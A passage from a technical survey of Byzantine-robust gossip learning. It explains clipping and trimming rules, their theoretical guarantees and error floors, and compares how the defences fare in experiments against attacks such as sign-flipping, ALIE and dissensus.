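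A loss of about one point is small compared with the collapse of both clipping rules under sign-flipping. In this experiment, balanced weights made no difference once a rule had failed to contain the attack. The octopus test covers only one small network and one easy task, and the loss could be larger in networks with a strong hub, or if a few nodes hold the only examples of something the model must learn.

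### Clipping with equal and unequal radii

With projection, equal weighting depends on whether the two ends of a link use the same radius. Suppose two honest nodes hold 0 and 10 and give each other weight 0.25. The node at 0 has a radius of 2, so it moves up by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The node at 10 has a radius of 6, so it moves down by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. They now hold 0.5 and 8.5, and their mean has fallen from 5 to 4.5 without any attacker. If they keep averaging with these radii and take no gradient steps, they eventually agree on about 3.2.

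If both use a radius of 2, they move to 0.5 and 9.5, and the mean stays at 5 because the shifts are equal and opposite.

Dezhboro and colleagues prove that this holds for a whole network if linked nodes give each other equal weights and all nodes use the same radius. Clipping a difference of length d to τ has the same effect as multiplying the link's weight by τ/d. With a shared radius, the nodes at both ends of a link multiply its weight by the same number, and each adds the weight it removed to the weight on its own value. The clipped step is therefore ordinary averaging with a different doubly stochastic matrix. In the example, both weights fall from 0.25 to 0.05. With radii of 2 and 6, they would fall to 0.05 and 0.15, and the column sums would be 1.1 and 0.9.

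With a shared radius, clipping honest messages can thus slow agreement but cannot bias the honest mean. In one round, the difference between the two nodes shrinks from 10 to 9, whereas plain averaging would halve it. Byzantine messages still move the mean by at most δmax·τ per round.

In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues call the extra error from unequal radii asymmetric clipping bias, which adds to the bias that attackers cause. The mean stays unchanged as long as the two ends of each link use the same radius, even if radii differ between links. Two neighbours could, for instance, both use the smaller of their radii, but this would shorten more honest messages, and the proof for CS+ does not cover it.

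### Why self-centred clipping still counts as balanced

Wu and colleagues list self-centred clipping as a rule with balanced columns, although their formula allows a different radius at each node. As with IOS, the columns are still balanced because the virtual matrix can contain the original weights, before any clipping, and these are doubly stochastic. Any change that clipping makes then counts towards c.

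For the nodes at 0 and 10, the virtual averages are 2.5 and 7.5, and their mean is 5. With clipping radii of 2 and 6, the actual values are 0.5 and 8.5. The larger gap between an actual value and its virtual average is 2, at the node at 0, whose farthest honest model lies 7.5 from its virtual average. So c must be at least 2/7.5, or about 0.27, while χ² is zero. If the matrix held the clipped weights instead, c could be zero and χ² would be 0.01.

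Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different bounds. The factor c²|H| + χ² is at least 0.14 in the first and at least 0.01 in the second. The second description is hard to use over a whole training run because the theorem assumes one fixed matrix, and the clipped weights change every round.

All nodes in the octopus test used a radius of 0.3, so self-centred clipping also preserved the honest mean in the actual updates. This result does not carry over to ClippedGossip with the nearest-neighbour heuristic or to CS+, where each node computes its own radius.

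A user can check a particular set-up without computing any virtual matrix by starting honest nodes from different known values, running the defence without attackers or gradient steps, and comparing the nodes' mean before and after. Any change in the mean comes from the defence. The starting values should differ about as much as the models do in training, because smaller differences may pass through unclipped.

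### What a shared radius costs

The user can easily set the same fixed radius at every node, but no fixed radius works for every distance between honest models. A radius that adapts to the models can be the same at every node only if it depends on the whole network.

Gaucher and colleagues propose such a radius, which they call the global clipping rule. Let m be the number of links between honest and Byzantine nodes and s the communication step size. In each round, the radius must be small enough that

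clipped length ≥ Δ · total length + (s·m²/|H|) · (sum of all radii so far).

The total length is the sum of the differences, measured before clipping, over all links between honest nodes. The clipped length is the same sum over only the links that the radius affects. Δ measures how far Byzantine messages can push honest models apart in this network, and it must be below 1. The last term limits the bias that attackers may have caused through the current round. If no positive radius satisfies the condition, the radius becomes zero and the nodes stop communicating.

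With a small enough step size, this rule guarantees that the total squared distance between the honest models and their correct mean never increases. Rules with local radii lack this guarantee. Communication ends once the possible extra bias outweighs the expected gain in agreement.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the honest nodes may never agree. Gaucher and colleagues show this with an example in which one honest node differs from all the others. Suppose there are ten honest nodes. Node K holds 1 and the other nine hold 0, so the correct mean is 0.1. K has three neighbours, all honest. Byzantine nodes have four links to the other honest nodes, at most one to each, and always report 0.

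A shared radius has to affect at least four links, because otherwise the attackers could send four enormous values and at least one would arrive unclipped. The radius can therefore be no larger than the fourth-largest difference in the network. Only K's three links carry any difference, so the fourth-largest is zero. The radius must then be zero too, and no node moves in this round or any later one.

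CS+ gives a different result on the same network. With b = 1 and unit weights, each node uses its own second-largest difference as its radius. K has three differences of 1, so its radius is 1 and it moves towards 0. Each of K's neighbours has one difference of 1 and the rest are 0, so its radius is 0 and it stays where it is. All ten nodes end up agreeing on 0, and their total squared error falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but K's data have no influence on the result.

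The global rule is also hard to run because the nodes have to agree on one radius even though some of them may lie. Gaucher and colleagues argue that agreeing on an upper limit for a single number is easier than averaging whole models, but they concede that such coordination is difficult in general. They also offer a simpler version that requires only a count of clipped links. In their simulations, this version usually set the radius to zero.

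The requirement that Δ be below 1 excludes many networks. If all honest nodes are linked to one another and each has k Byzantine neighbours, having more than 4k³ honest nodes is enough to meet the requirement for models with many parameters. With three Byzantine neighbours per honest node, this is more than 108 honest nodes.

Gaucher and colleagues compared the rules by having nodes average random vectors, without any training. In a fully connected network of 16 honest nodes and two attackers pushing in the same direction, the global rule had the smallest error, even though the honest nodes never fully agreed. With local radii, the nodes reached agreement, but bias made their total error rise again as they converged. Gaucher and colleagues therefore question whether exact agreement is always the right aim.

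In a sparser network, 15 honest nodes formed a grid with wrap-around edges, and a sixteenth was linked to all of them. Each honest node had two Byzantine neighbours. Δ was about 1.5, so the global rule allowed no communication.

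## Comparing the guarantees on bias and convergence

Guarantees for filters and projections usually rest on different assumptions, which makes the two families hard to compare. Gaucher and colleagues write both families in a common form, where a single constant describes how well a rule resists attack.

### Summing differences robustly

Node i does not combine its neighbours' models directly. It applies a rule F to the differences zⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ and moves its model by the result times a step size s:

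xᵢ ← xᵢ + s · F(z₁, z₂, …).

If F is the plain weighted sum, the method is gossip averaging. If F drops the longest differences up to a total weight of b, it is geometric trimming, the general version of nearest-neighbour averaging. If F shortens long differences, it is CS+ or ClippedGossip, depending on how the node sets the radius.

A node that knew its honest neighbours would compute the weighted sum of their differences alone. Gaucher and colleagues call F a (b, ρ)-robust summation if its squared error never exceeds a set multiple of the honest neighbours' squared differences:

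‖F − Σ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρ · b · Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖².

Both sums cover only honest neighbours. The inequality must hold for all messages and every choice of Byzantine neighbours with total weight up to b. The right-hand side contains no Byzantine message, so attackers cannot raise the limit by sending larger values. The robustness constant ρ depends only on the rule, and a smaller ρ means better protection.

### One input through both rules

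Suppose a node has seven honest neighbours and one attacker, all with weight 1, and b = 1. Six of the honest differences are 1 and the seventh is 3, so the correct sum is 9. Trimming drops the longest difference, while CS+ shortens it to the length of the second longest.

| Rule | Attacker's difference is 100 | Attacker's difference is −2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric trimming | 9 (error 0) | 3.1 (error 5.9) |
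| CS+ | 12 (error 3) | 6 (error 3) |

If the attacker sends 100, trimming drops that message and recovers the correct sum, while CS+ counts it as 3. If the attacker sends −2.9, trimming drops the honest 3 and keeps the attacker's value, so the node loses the 3 and is also pulled 2.9 in the wrong direction. CS+ shortens the honest 3 to 2.9, and the attacker's −2.9 cancels it.

Trimming therefore does better against crude attacks and worse against an attacker that stays just inside the longest honest difference. Gaucher and colleagues prove that ρ is 4 for trimming and 2 for CS+. The honest squared differences add up to 15 here, so the squared error is at most 60 for trimming and 30 for CS+. The larger of the two actual squared errors is 34.8 for trimming and 9 for CS+.

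A better proof could not lower the constant for trimming. If the six smaller honest differences were 0 instead of 1, the error would still be 5.9, but the bound would fall to 4 × 9 = 36, barely above the squared error of 34.8.

The constant for CS+ is slightly larger than necessary when all weights are 1. The radius equals the 2b-th longest difference, which clipping leaves unchanged, so at most 2b − 1 honest differences contribute to the error bound, and the factor ρb = 2b can be reduced to 2b − 1. With b = 1, the error never exceeds the longest honest difference, whatever the attacker sends.

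### From one node to the whole network

A small error at each node does not guarantee progress, because the honest nodes may be so weakly connected that their pull on one another is smaller still. The main theorem of Gaucher and colleagues compares the two effects. If 2ρb < μ2 and s is at most one over the largest Laplacian eigenvalue of the honest subgraph, one round guarantees

(1/|H|) Σ‖xᵢ⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − s(μ2 − 2ρb)) · (1/|H|) Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

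where x̄ is the honest mean before the round. The left-hand side includes both the remaining disagreement and any shift of the mean. A second bound limits the squared shift alone to 2ρbs times the initial disagreement.

The proof has four steps:

1. A robust round equals a round of plain gossip among the honest nodes plus an error at each node.
2. Let Q be the weighted sum of squared differences over all honest links. The nodes' squared errors add up to at most 2ρbQ, because each link counts once at either end.
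3. Plain gossip lowers the total squared disagreement by at least sQ. The errors can cancel at most the fraction 2ρb/μ2 of that reduction.
4. Q is at least μ2 times the total squared disagreement, which turns the remaining reduction into the rate above.

### How many attackers each rule tolerates

In a complete graph with unit weights, μ2 equals the number of honest nodes and b equals the number of attackers. The condition 2ρb < μ2 then requires attackers to make up less than 1/(2ρ + 1) of all nodes. The last column of the table uses the network of two 13-node cliques in which each node has eight links to the other clique, where μ2 is 16.

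| Rule | ρ | Condition | Byzantine share in a complete graph | Largest b if μ2 = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric trimming | 4 | 8b < μ2 | below 1/9 | 1 |
| CS+ | 2 | 4b < μ2 | below 1/5 | 3 |
| Best oracle clipping | 1 | 2b < μ2 | below 1/3 | 7 |

The oracle in the last row sets its radius using only honest neighbours, so no real node can run it. It reaches the limit that applies to any algorithm, so clipping can be optimal in principle, and the difficulty is choosing the radius. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can reach ρ = 1. By the count above, CS+ reaches it in the special case of unit weights and b = 1.

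They also prove ρ = 4 for the oracle radius √(A/b) of He and colleagues, where A is the weighted sum of squared honest differences. The sharper inequality given earlier lowers ρ to about 1.6, or to 1 if the radius is halved.

The conditions in the earlier papers are stricter. The theorem of He and colleagues guarantees that a round reduces disagreement only if their spectral gap γ exceeds a constant times √δmax. For networks in which every node has the same number of links, Gaucher and colleagues translate this into Kb ≤ γμ2, where K is a large constant and γ is now the ratio of the smallest non-zero Laplacian eigenvalue to the largest. When γ = 0.01, the extra factor γ makes this condition a hundred times stricter than 4b < μ2, before counting K.

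Gaucher and colleagues summarize Wu and colleagues' condition for IOS as 8b√|H| ≤ μ2, so the tolerated share of attackers shrinks as the network grows. In a complete graph with 100 honest nodes, this allows one attacker, whereas the conditions above allow 12 for trimming and 24 for CS+. The summary overstates the guarantee for IOS, whose proof covers even one attacker only in complete graphs with thousands of honest nodes.

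Filters designed for a central server also fit the common form if nodes apply them to differences. Their guarantees bound the squared error by λ times the variance of the honest inputs. In a complete graph, the condition 2ρb < μ2 becomes λ < 1/2. With the values of λ given earlier for a central server, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean satisfies this condition when fewer than about one in 15 nodes are Byzantine. Krum and the geometric median never satisfy it, even with no Byzantine nodes.

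### Limits of a proof and failures of a rule

A rule can work well in cases its proof does not cover. Wu and colleagues tested IOS on random networks of 20 honest nodes with very different data, and it performed consistently well with fewer than seven attackers. Their proof would not cover even one Byzantine neighbour in networks of that size.

In the two-clique network, actual failures can be found by hand. Suppose all nodes in one clique hold 0 and all nodes in the other hold 1. Each node has b Byzantine neighbours, as well as eight honest neighbours in the other clique whose values differ from its own by 1.

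Under trimming, the attackers report values just under 1 away in the opposite direction. The node drops b honest messages from the other clique and keeps the b Byzantine ones, so the net pull towards the other clique falls from 8 to about 8 − 2b, the smallest any attack can make it. The pull is zero at b = 4, and for larger b the cliques move apart.

Under CS+, the attackers' best strategy is to send each node a copy of its own model. The radius is the 2b-th longest difference, and only eight differences are above zero. The radius is therefore 1 at b = 4, but at b = 5 it drops to 0 and no node moves.

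| Byzantine neighbours per node | Geometric trimming | CS+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved to make progress | proved to make progress |
| 2 or 3 | makes progress from this start, no general proof | proved to make progress |
| 4 | stalls | proved, using the factor 2b − 1 |
| 5 to 7 | can be driven apart | stalls |

The numbers of attackers the two methods are proven to tolerate differ by a factor of two, but the first failures found here are only one attacker apart. CS+ fails with one more attacker than its proof allows, so no better analysis could extend its guarantee on this network. Trimming has neither a proof nor an observed failure at two or three attackers, and other starting values might make it fail there.

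With five to seven attackers, the best oracle clipping still works, so the general limit 2b < μ2 does not rule out success. CS+ fails in this range because of its own rule.

### Trimming and clipping with the same threshold

An earlier proof, in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* by Gaucher and colleagues, compares the two operations more directly. All links have weight 1, and b is again the largest number of Byzantine neighbours. Each node sets a threshold that affects the differences from exactly 2b neighbours, then either shortens those differences to the threshold or discards them.

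Let δ be b divided by the largest Laplacian eigenvalue of the honest subgraph. Clipping is guaranteed to bring the honest nodes to agreement if δ < γ²/4, and trimming if δ < γ²/16. The final bias, relative to the square root of the initial disagreement, is at most

2√δ/(γ − 2√δ) for clipping and 4√δ/(γ − 4√δ) for trimming.

Replacing δ with 4δ in the first formula gives the second, and the proven rate of agreement changes in the same way. So trimming against one Byzantine neighbour has the same guarantee as clipping against four, and their bounds are otherwise identical. The paper describes local trimming as almost as efficient as clipping.

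The factor of 4 has the same two causes as the loss in the worked example. Discarding an honest message removes up to its full length from the sum, and a surviving Byzantine message can add nearly the same length in the wrong direction. Together, these double the bound on the error, which is then squared in the condition.

The paper does not optimize the constant for trimming, and it notes that discarding fewer neighbours might improve it. The later framework discards only b neighbours instead of 2b, and its proof narrows the gap between clipping and trimming to a factor of 2. It also removes a factor of γ from both conditions. On the two-clique network, where γ is about 0.64, the earlier conditions allow two Byzantine neighbours for clipping and none for trimming, while the later conditions allow three for clipping and one for trimming.

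This near-equivalence applies to filters that measure distance from the node's own model, but not to medians, Krum or tests of a model's loss.

### Agreement bought with bias

A central server can give all nodes the same model in one round. In a sparse network, nodes need many rounds to agree, and attackers can shift the mean in each round.

Let Δ = 2ρb/μ2, which is a different quantity from the Δ in the global clipping rule. With the largest permitted step size, one round leaves at most 1 − γ(1 − Δ) of the initial disagreement. Further rounds multiply this factor, so disagreement shrinks geometrically. The squared bias after any number of rounds is at most

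4Δ/(γ(1 − Δ)²)

times the initial disagreement.

For CS+ with b = 1, a network where μ2 is 8 and the largest Laplacian eigenvalue is 16 has Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. After one round, the total error is at most 0.75 times the initial disagreement. But if the run continues to full agreement, the theorem guarantees only that the squared bias is at most 16 times the initial disagreement.

The table shows how the two bounds develop, with the initial disagreement set to 1.

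| Rounds | Disagreement at most | Squared bias at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 8.1 |
| no limit | 0 | 13.9 |

The last value is below 16 because the short formula rounds up. The bias stays finite because attackers can shift the mean in each round only in proportion to the square root of the current disagreement, which keeps shrinking. The bias grows so large because the proof assumes every shift is of maximum size and in the same direction.

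Actual bias may therefore be much smaller. But the rise itself is real, and it appeared in the simulations with local radii described earlier.

Repeating the one-round guarantee does not prevent this, because each round brings the models closer, on average, to the honest mean at the start of that round, which may already have moved away from its original value.

For γ = 0.5, the short formula guarantees a final error below the initial disagreement only if Δ is less than about 0.10. With CS+ and b = 1, this requires a μ2 of about 40, compared with 4 for the basic condition. A network can therefore satisfy the condition for a single round and still be poorly suited to averaging until all nodes agree.

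### Error floors in training

During training, gradient steps keep creating disagreement between nodes because each node computes its gradients on its own data. The guarantees bound the squared gradient norm of the honest nodes' average loss, averaged over the run. This bound falls to a nonzero error floor that more training does not reduce.

With the oracle radius, and provided that δmax is at most of order γ², He and colleagues prove a floor of order

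δmax ζ²/γ².

The bound on the error floor therefore scales with 1/γ², where γ is the spectral gap, so reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound a hundred times larger with the same attackers and data. Disagreement between the honest models still falls in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, so the honest nodes can agree more and more closely on a model whose error does not improve.

Attackers also slow training. The number of rounds needed to get within ε of the floor grows mainly as (σ²/ε²)(1/n + δmax), where σ² is the sampling noise and n the number of nodes. With n = 100 and no attackers, the second factor is 0.01. With δmax = 0.1 it is 0.11, so the bound on the number of rounds is about 11 times as large. The terms that depend on γ grow more slowly as ε shrinks, so the shape of the network matters more for the floor than for the final speed.

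Gaucher and colleagues obtain their training bounds from a general theorem that Sadegh Farhadkhani and others published in 2023. It describes the communication between two gradient steps by two numbers, the share a of disagreement that remains and the squared bias v relative to the initial disagreement. The floor is then of order Cζ², with

C = u + v + uv and u = a(1 + a)/(1 − a)².

One round of averaging gives a = 1 − γ(1 − Δ) and v = γΔ. With enough rounds, a is close to zero and v is the accumulated bias 4Δ/(γ(1 − Δ)²). For γ = 0.5, the results are:

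| Δ | C with one round per gradient step | C with many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 16 |

More averaging improves the bound even though it lets bias accumulate, because leftover disagreement loosens the bound more than bias does. But it requires more communication. The number of rounds needed between gradient steps is of order 1/(γ(1 − Δ)), up to a logarithmic factor. That is about 4 for the network in the last row, but over 100 if γ is 0.01.

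In the first row, the one-round bound leaves a floor of 3ζ² even without attackers, whereas the bound of He and colleagues correctly gives zero. This part of the floor comes from the proof, so it is not evidence that one round per gradient step is inadequate.

With many rounds and few attackers, the floor is of order Δζ²/γ. With doubly stochastic weights, Δ is at most of order δmax/γ, so the floor is at most of order δmax ζ²/γ², as in the earlier result. The newer result doesn't lower the floor, but it provides a radius that nodes can compute and covers a wider range of networks.

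*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* gives the floor in Wu and colleagues' bound as order δmax²|H|ζ²/(γ − √|H|δmax)³. In a complete graph with few attackers, this is larger than the floor of He and colleagues by a factor of roughly the number of attackers. It also grows without limit as √|H|δmax approaches γ.

### What momentum can remove

In the bound of Wu and colleagues, both sampling noise and differences in data raise the error floor. They note that momentum or variance reduction could remove the contribution from sampling noise.

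If the model barely changes from round to round, the momentum average reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β). The factor is 19 for β = 0.9 and 199 for β = 0.99, the two values that Gaucher and colleagues use in their experiments. The honest models then lie closer together, so the clipping radius is smaller.

He and colleagues tie momentum to the learning rate η by setting 1 − β = 3ηL, where L measures how quickly the gradients change as the model's parameters change. With a smaller learning rate, momentum therefore averages gradients over more rounds. This averaging protects against attackers, and it also speeds up their method slightly even when all nodes are honest.

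But momentum cannot remove ζ². If a hospital treats unusual patients, its gradient differs from the others' in every round, and averaging over time only makes that difference clearer.

### Why differing data leave an error

Lowering the learning rate η does not remove the floor either. After one gradient step, honest models differ by roughly ηζ, so attackers can shift the honest models' mean by about √v · ηζ. The useful part of the step is η times the gradient of the average loss. Both are proportional to η, so progress is no longer guaranteed once the gradient has fallen to about √v · ζ.

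Neither filtering nor projection can avoid this, because a Byzantine node can behave exactly like an honest node with unusual data. For example, suppose ten nodes are all linked to one another, and each node's loss is half the squared distance to its own number. Nine nodes have the number 0, and the tenth acts as if it had 10.

- If the tenth node is honest, the correct model is 1.
- If it is Byzantine and invented its data, the correct model is 0.

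The other nine receive the same messages in both cases, so they must output the same model. In the second case, the honest data are identical and ζ² is zero, so a rule whose error vanishes with ζ² must output 0. That output misses the correct model by 1 in the first case, where ζ² is 9. With a Byzantine share of 0.1, δmax ζ² is 0.9, close to the squared error of 1.

This argument depends only on what the nodes receive, so it applies whether a filter discards the tenth node's message or a projection shortens it. He et al. report the same order, δmax ζ², for their method in complete graphs and for the best earlier method with a central server. For sparse networks, their bound has an additional factor of 1/γ².

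The error floor can disappear if the data satisfy stronger conditions. He et al. point to models with so many parameters that one model fits every honest node's data. All honest gradients then vanish at the same point, so the differences between them shrink as training approaches it. The other way to eliminate the floor is to identify and remove the attackers, after which the remaining nodes can converge exactly.

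## Testing a defence under attack

A rule can withstand attacks that its proof doesn't cover, as IOS did, so anyone choosing a defence needs test results as well as proofs. Published results conflict on which rule is best, mostly because the tests use different attacks, clipping radii, networks and data.

### Setting up the test

A defence's accuracy under attack means little on its own. Three other runs put it in context:

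1. **Plain averaging without attackers** gives the accuracy that a perfect defence could reach.
2. **Plain averaging under the same attack** reveals whether the attack does any damage. If it doesn't, a high score for the defence proves nothing.
3. **Training alone**, with no communication, is out of the attackers' reach. A node whose defence scores lower than this would do better to disconnect.

A defence needs to be tested both when nodes hold identical data and when their data differ. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, nodes training alone on identical data came within about 1.5 points of attack-free averaging, so a rule that ignored every neighbour would have looked almost perfect. When each node held only one digit, training alone was no better than guessing, so any higher score required information from other nodes.

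A test also needs both dense and sparse networks. Gaucher and colleagues drew random graphs with link probabilities from about 0.25 to 1, at which every honest node is linked to every other. Lie He and colleagues tested averaging without training and varied the attackers' weight, δmax, together with the spectral gap, γ. The error of ClippedGossip rose almost in line with δmax/γ², but followed neither δmax nor 1/γ² alone. A test that changes only the number of attackers can therefore miss the point at which a sparse network fails.

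Accuracy and disagreement have to be read together, because honest nodes can agree almost perfectly on a useless model. With one digit per node, the geometric median under one of Wu and colleagues' attacks ended with a disagreement of 0.0000005 and an accuracy of 8.36%. It also helps to record the accuracy of the worst honest node and of the model obtained by averaging all honest models, since the averaged model can be poor even when each clique's own model is good.

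Finally, the attack has to be designed for the defence being tested. Gaucher and colleagues warn that a badly designed attack makes trimming rules look better than they are, because the filter discards the Byzantine messages and the run becomes ordinary training. Their attackers choose a direction and then search, separately for each honest node, for the message length that causes the largest error in that node's sum. This is a harder test for a filter than an attack with one fixed strength.

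### What the standard attacks send

In **sign-flipping**, already used in the octopus test, the attacker sends a message close to −x when the honest models are close to x. This message is about 2‖x‖ away from the honest models and usually easy to spot, but it pulls them towards zero in every round.

**Inner-product manipulation** was designed for training with a server. Attackers send −ε times the average honest gradient, aiming to give the combined update a negative inner product with the honest gradient, so that it points uphill. If 2 of 12 nodes do this and the server averages equally, the result is (10 − 2ε)/12 times the honest gradient, so ε must exceed 5 for the attack to work. Against a robust rule, a small ε can be more dangerous, because when honest gradients vary widely, the message lies within their spread, and a rule that selects it takes a step in the wrong direction. Nodes in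 a decentralized network exchange models instead of gradients, so the attack needs adapting. Wu and colleagues treat sign-flipping as one version of it.

**"A little is enough"**, or ALIE, hides a small shift in the normal variation between honest models. For each parameter, the attackers compute the honest mean μ and standard deviation σ and send μ − zσ. They choose z so that enough honest values lie even farther out on the same side to form a majority together with their own. As He and colleagues give the rule, z is the largest value for which

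Φ(z) < (n − b − s)/(n − b), with s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − b.

Here n is the number of nodes, b the number of attackers, s the number of honest nodes they need for a majority, and Φ(z) the share of a normal distribution below z. With 12 attackers among 50 nodes, z is about 0.34. If all d parameters have the same standard deviation σ across honest nodes, a typical honest model lies about σ√d from the mean, while the attackers' message lies zσ√d from it. The message is therefore about a third as far from the mean as a typical honest model, whatever the size of the model, so its distance from the average is no reason for a filter to drop it.

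With 2 attackers among 12 nodes, the same formula gives z = 0, so the attackers send the honest mean. An ALIE test on a small network can therefore be almost harmless to plain averaging.

In **sample duplication**, a Byzantine node picks one of its target's honest neighbours at random and sends the target a copy of that neighbour's model. Every message is then an honest node's model, and the attack does harm only by giving the copied node extra influence.

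**Isolation** and **dissensus** cancel what a node could learn from its honest neighbours. Let P be the honest pull on node i, Σ wᵢₖ(xₖ − xᵢ) over its honest neighbours, and let δᵢ be the weight of its Byzantine neighbours. A dissensus attacker sends

xᵢ − εP/δᵢ.

With ε = 1 and plain averaging, the node doesn't move, just as if it were isolated. With ε above 1, it moves away from its honest neighbours. If the honest pull is 0.6 and the Byzantine weight is 0.2, the attacker must send a message 3 units from the node on the opposite side to cancel the pull completely. Attackers with little weight must therefore send conspicuous messages or accept a smaller effect.

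If linked honest nodes give each other equal weights, the dissensus pushes sum to zero across the honest nodes. Under plain averaging, the attack then does not move the honest mean and only increases the disagreement among honest nodes. A test that records only the average model could miss this attack.

**Spectral heterogeneity**, which Gaucher and colleagues introduced, concentrates on the disagreement that averaging removes most slowly. They call dissensus short-sighted because it maximizes the differences after the next round only. On the line A–B–C with models 0, 3 and 9, the two attacks push the nodes in these proportions:

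| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissensus | −3 | −3 | +6 |
| Spectral heterogeneity | −4.5 | 0 | +4.5 |

The difference between the rows is (1.5, −3, 1.5), a multiple of the pattern (1, −2, 1). One round of gossip with step size 1/3 removes this pattern entirely, so that part of the dissensus attack is wasted. Spectral heterogeneity uses only the pattern (1, 0, −1), which shrinks by just a third each round. In general, the attackers use the eigenvector for μ2. In a network of two loosely joined cliques, they push one clique up and the other down.

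A filter should be weakest against messages inside the honest spread, such as those of ALIE and sample duplication, because it has to discard something and will often discard an honest message. A projection keeps the honest messages but lets part of every Byzantine message through, so an attack that pushes in a constant direction should harm it more. The isolation, dissensus and spectral heterogeneity attacks can harm either kind of rule if the attackers adjust the length of their messages to suit the rule.

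### Ten honest nodes against two attackers

The fullest published comparison of these attacks is in Wu and colleagues' two-castle test, with ten honest and two Byzantine nodes. The model is a softmax classifier, a single layer with about 7,850 weights, trained on handwritten digits. Each honest node had images of only one digit. These are the average accuracies of the honest nodes, in per cent:

| Rule | Random noise | Sign-flipping | Isolation | Duplication | ALIE |
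|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 15.79 | 48.99 | 10.00 | 91.66 | 91.11 |
| Geometric median | 89.66 | 8.36 | 10.00 | 89.90 | 88.63 |
| Krum | 19.74 | 10.10 | 19.74 | 29.17 | 82.62 |
| Trimmed mean | 90.08 | 72.02 | 58.53 | 87.21 | 77.85 |
| Decentralized RSA | 89.24 | 11.35 | 78.87 | 86.06 | 61.37 |
| Self-centred clipping | 91.55 | 48.99 | 86.12 | 91.65 | 91.11 |
| IOS | 91.68 | 91.66 | 91.64 | 88.84 | 82.78 |

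The results for IOS and self-centred clipping fit the expected pattern. IOS detected the flipped models and lost almost no accuracy, while clipping fell to 48.99%. Under ALIE, clipping did better, with 91.11% accuracy compared with 82.78% for IOS.

ALIE barely harmed plain averaging, which scored 91.11%, compared with 91.73% without an attack. The Byzantine messages were therefore not very damaging in themselves, and IOS must have lost most of its accuracy by discarding honest messages. In this test each digit was on only one node, so a discarded message could be a neighbour's only direct source of that digit. With identical data, IOS reached 91.61% under the same attack. Duplication lowered IOS's accuracy by about three points for the same reason.

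Krum scored 17.45% without any attack and did far better under ALIE. It adopts a single model, and an honest node's model mostly reflects one digit. The ALIE message is close to the average of several honest models, so Krum probably improved by choosing the attackers' message.

Under the isolation attack, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell to 58.53%. Wu and colleagues say this is because it discards many messages, which makes it easy to cut a node off. But disagreement between the honest nodes was only 0.000002, compared with more than 0.1 when nodes trained alone, so they were still in contact and had agreed on a biased model. Nodes using the geometric median did become isolated, with an accuracy of 10% and disagreement above 0.1.

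IOS had the best worst-case result of these seven rules. The same pattern appeared in a random graph with ten honest nodes and two attackers, where each pair of nodes was linked with probability 0.7. Under sign-flipping, IOS scored 91.61% and self-centred clipping scored 20.89%. Under ALIE, IOS scored 86.61% and self-centred clipping scored 91.21%.

### A radius that clipped nothing

Self-centred clipping and plain averaging have the same accuracy in the table under sign-flipping and ALIE, and differ by 0.01 points under duplication. They also had the same disagreement under sign-flipping. This is probably because the fixed radius of 0.3 was too large to shorten the messages that mattered.

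This can happen, for example, when all honest nodes hold nearly the same model and attackers with weight δ send each of them its negative. Averaging then multiplies the model by 1 − 2δ, while each gradient step adds η‖g‖ to its length, where η is the learning rate and g the gradient. The two effects balance when the negated model is η‖g‖/δ away from the honest models.

Wu and colleagues used the learning rate 0.9/√(k + 1) in round k, which is about 0.028 after 1,000 rounds. If the gradient has length 1 and δ is 0.2, the flipped message is then only 0.14 away, less than half the radius, because the attackers have kept the model so small that its exact opposite is close to it. This distance shrinks as the learning rate falls, so clipping never affects the message.

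Clipping did help when Byzantine messages were farther away. Wu and colleagues' random noise has variance 1 in each of the 7,850 parameters, which puts the message about √7,850, or 89, from the honest average. Clipping reduced this distance to 0.3, and accuracy rose from 15.79% to 91.55%.

A much smaller radius would have helped against sign-flipping. Attackers can offset a gradient step as long as η‖g‖ is at most δτ. To let honest nodes keep learning until the gradient norm has fallen to 0.1, the radius after 1,000 rounds would have to be about 0.1 × 0.028/0.2 = 0.014, roughly a twentieth of the one used, and it would have to keep shrinking with the learning rate. A radius that adapts to the differences between honest models could do this, because those differences also shrink with the learning rate. The 48.99% was measured with one fixed radius, so it doesn't show how clipping performs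 in general.

Even with identical data, self-centred clipping with a radius of 0.1 scored 35.69% under sign-flipping, slightly above plain averaging (29.23%) and far below training alone (90.24%).

### Why clipping came first in an earlier test

He and colleagues judged clipping more favourably. They tested it on two networks with two attackers each. One was a small-world graph, a ring of ten honest nodes in which each link had a 15% chance of being rewired to a random node. The other was a torus, a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges are joined. The small-world graph had a spectral gap of 0.084, and the torus had a gap of 0.131. The honest nodes had different mixes of handwritten digits, and the attacks included ALIE, inner-product manipulation, wrong labels and reversed updates. ClippedGossip did best throughout, followed by the geometric median, and the rules generally did better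 on the torus, which has the larger gap.

This conflicts less with Wu and colleagues' results than it seems to, because He and colleagues compared clipping with the geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR, but not with IOS. In the two-castle table, clipping also beats the geometric median under all five attacks, and the trimmed mean under every attack except sign-flipping.

Their settings also suited clipping better. The learning rate was constant at 0.01 and the radius was 1, so a falling learning rate could not make the radius too large. They attached the attackers to randomly chosen honest nodes, which left many nodes without a Byzantine neighbour. Their ALIE attack may have been very weak. If n and b count the whole network, the formula gives z = 0 for the small-world graph and about 0.14 for the torus. Each result comes from a single run.

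Clipping did worse when He and colleagues placed attackers beside the weak link. They ran the dissensus attack with ε = 1.5 on two cliques with 11 honest nodes in total, and raised δmax while keeping the spectral gap and the data fixed. ClippedGossip's accuracy dropped significantly as δmax grew. At high values of δmax, the average of all the honest models did worse than the average within either clique, which suggests that the cliques had settled on different solutions.

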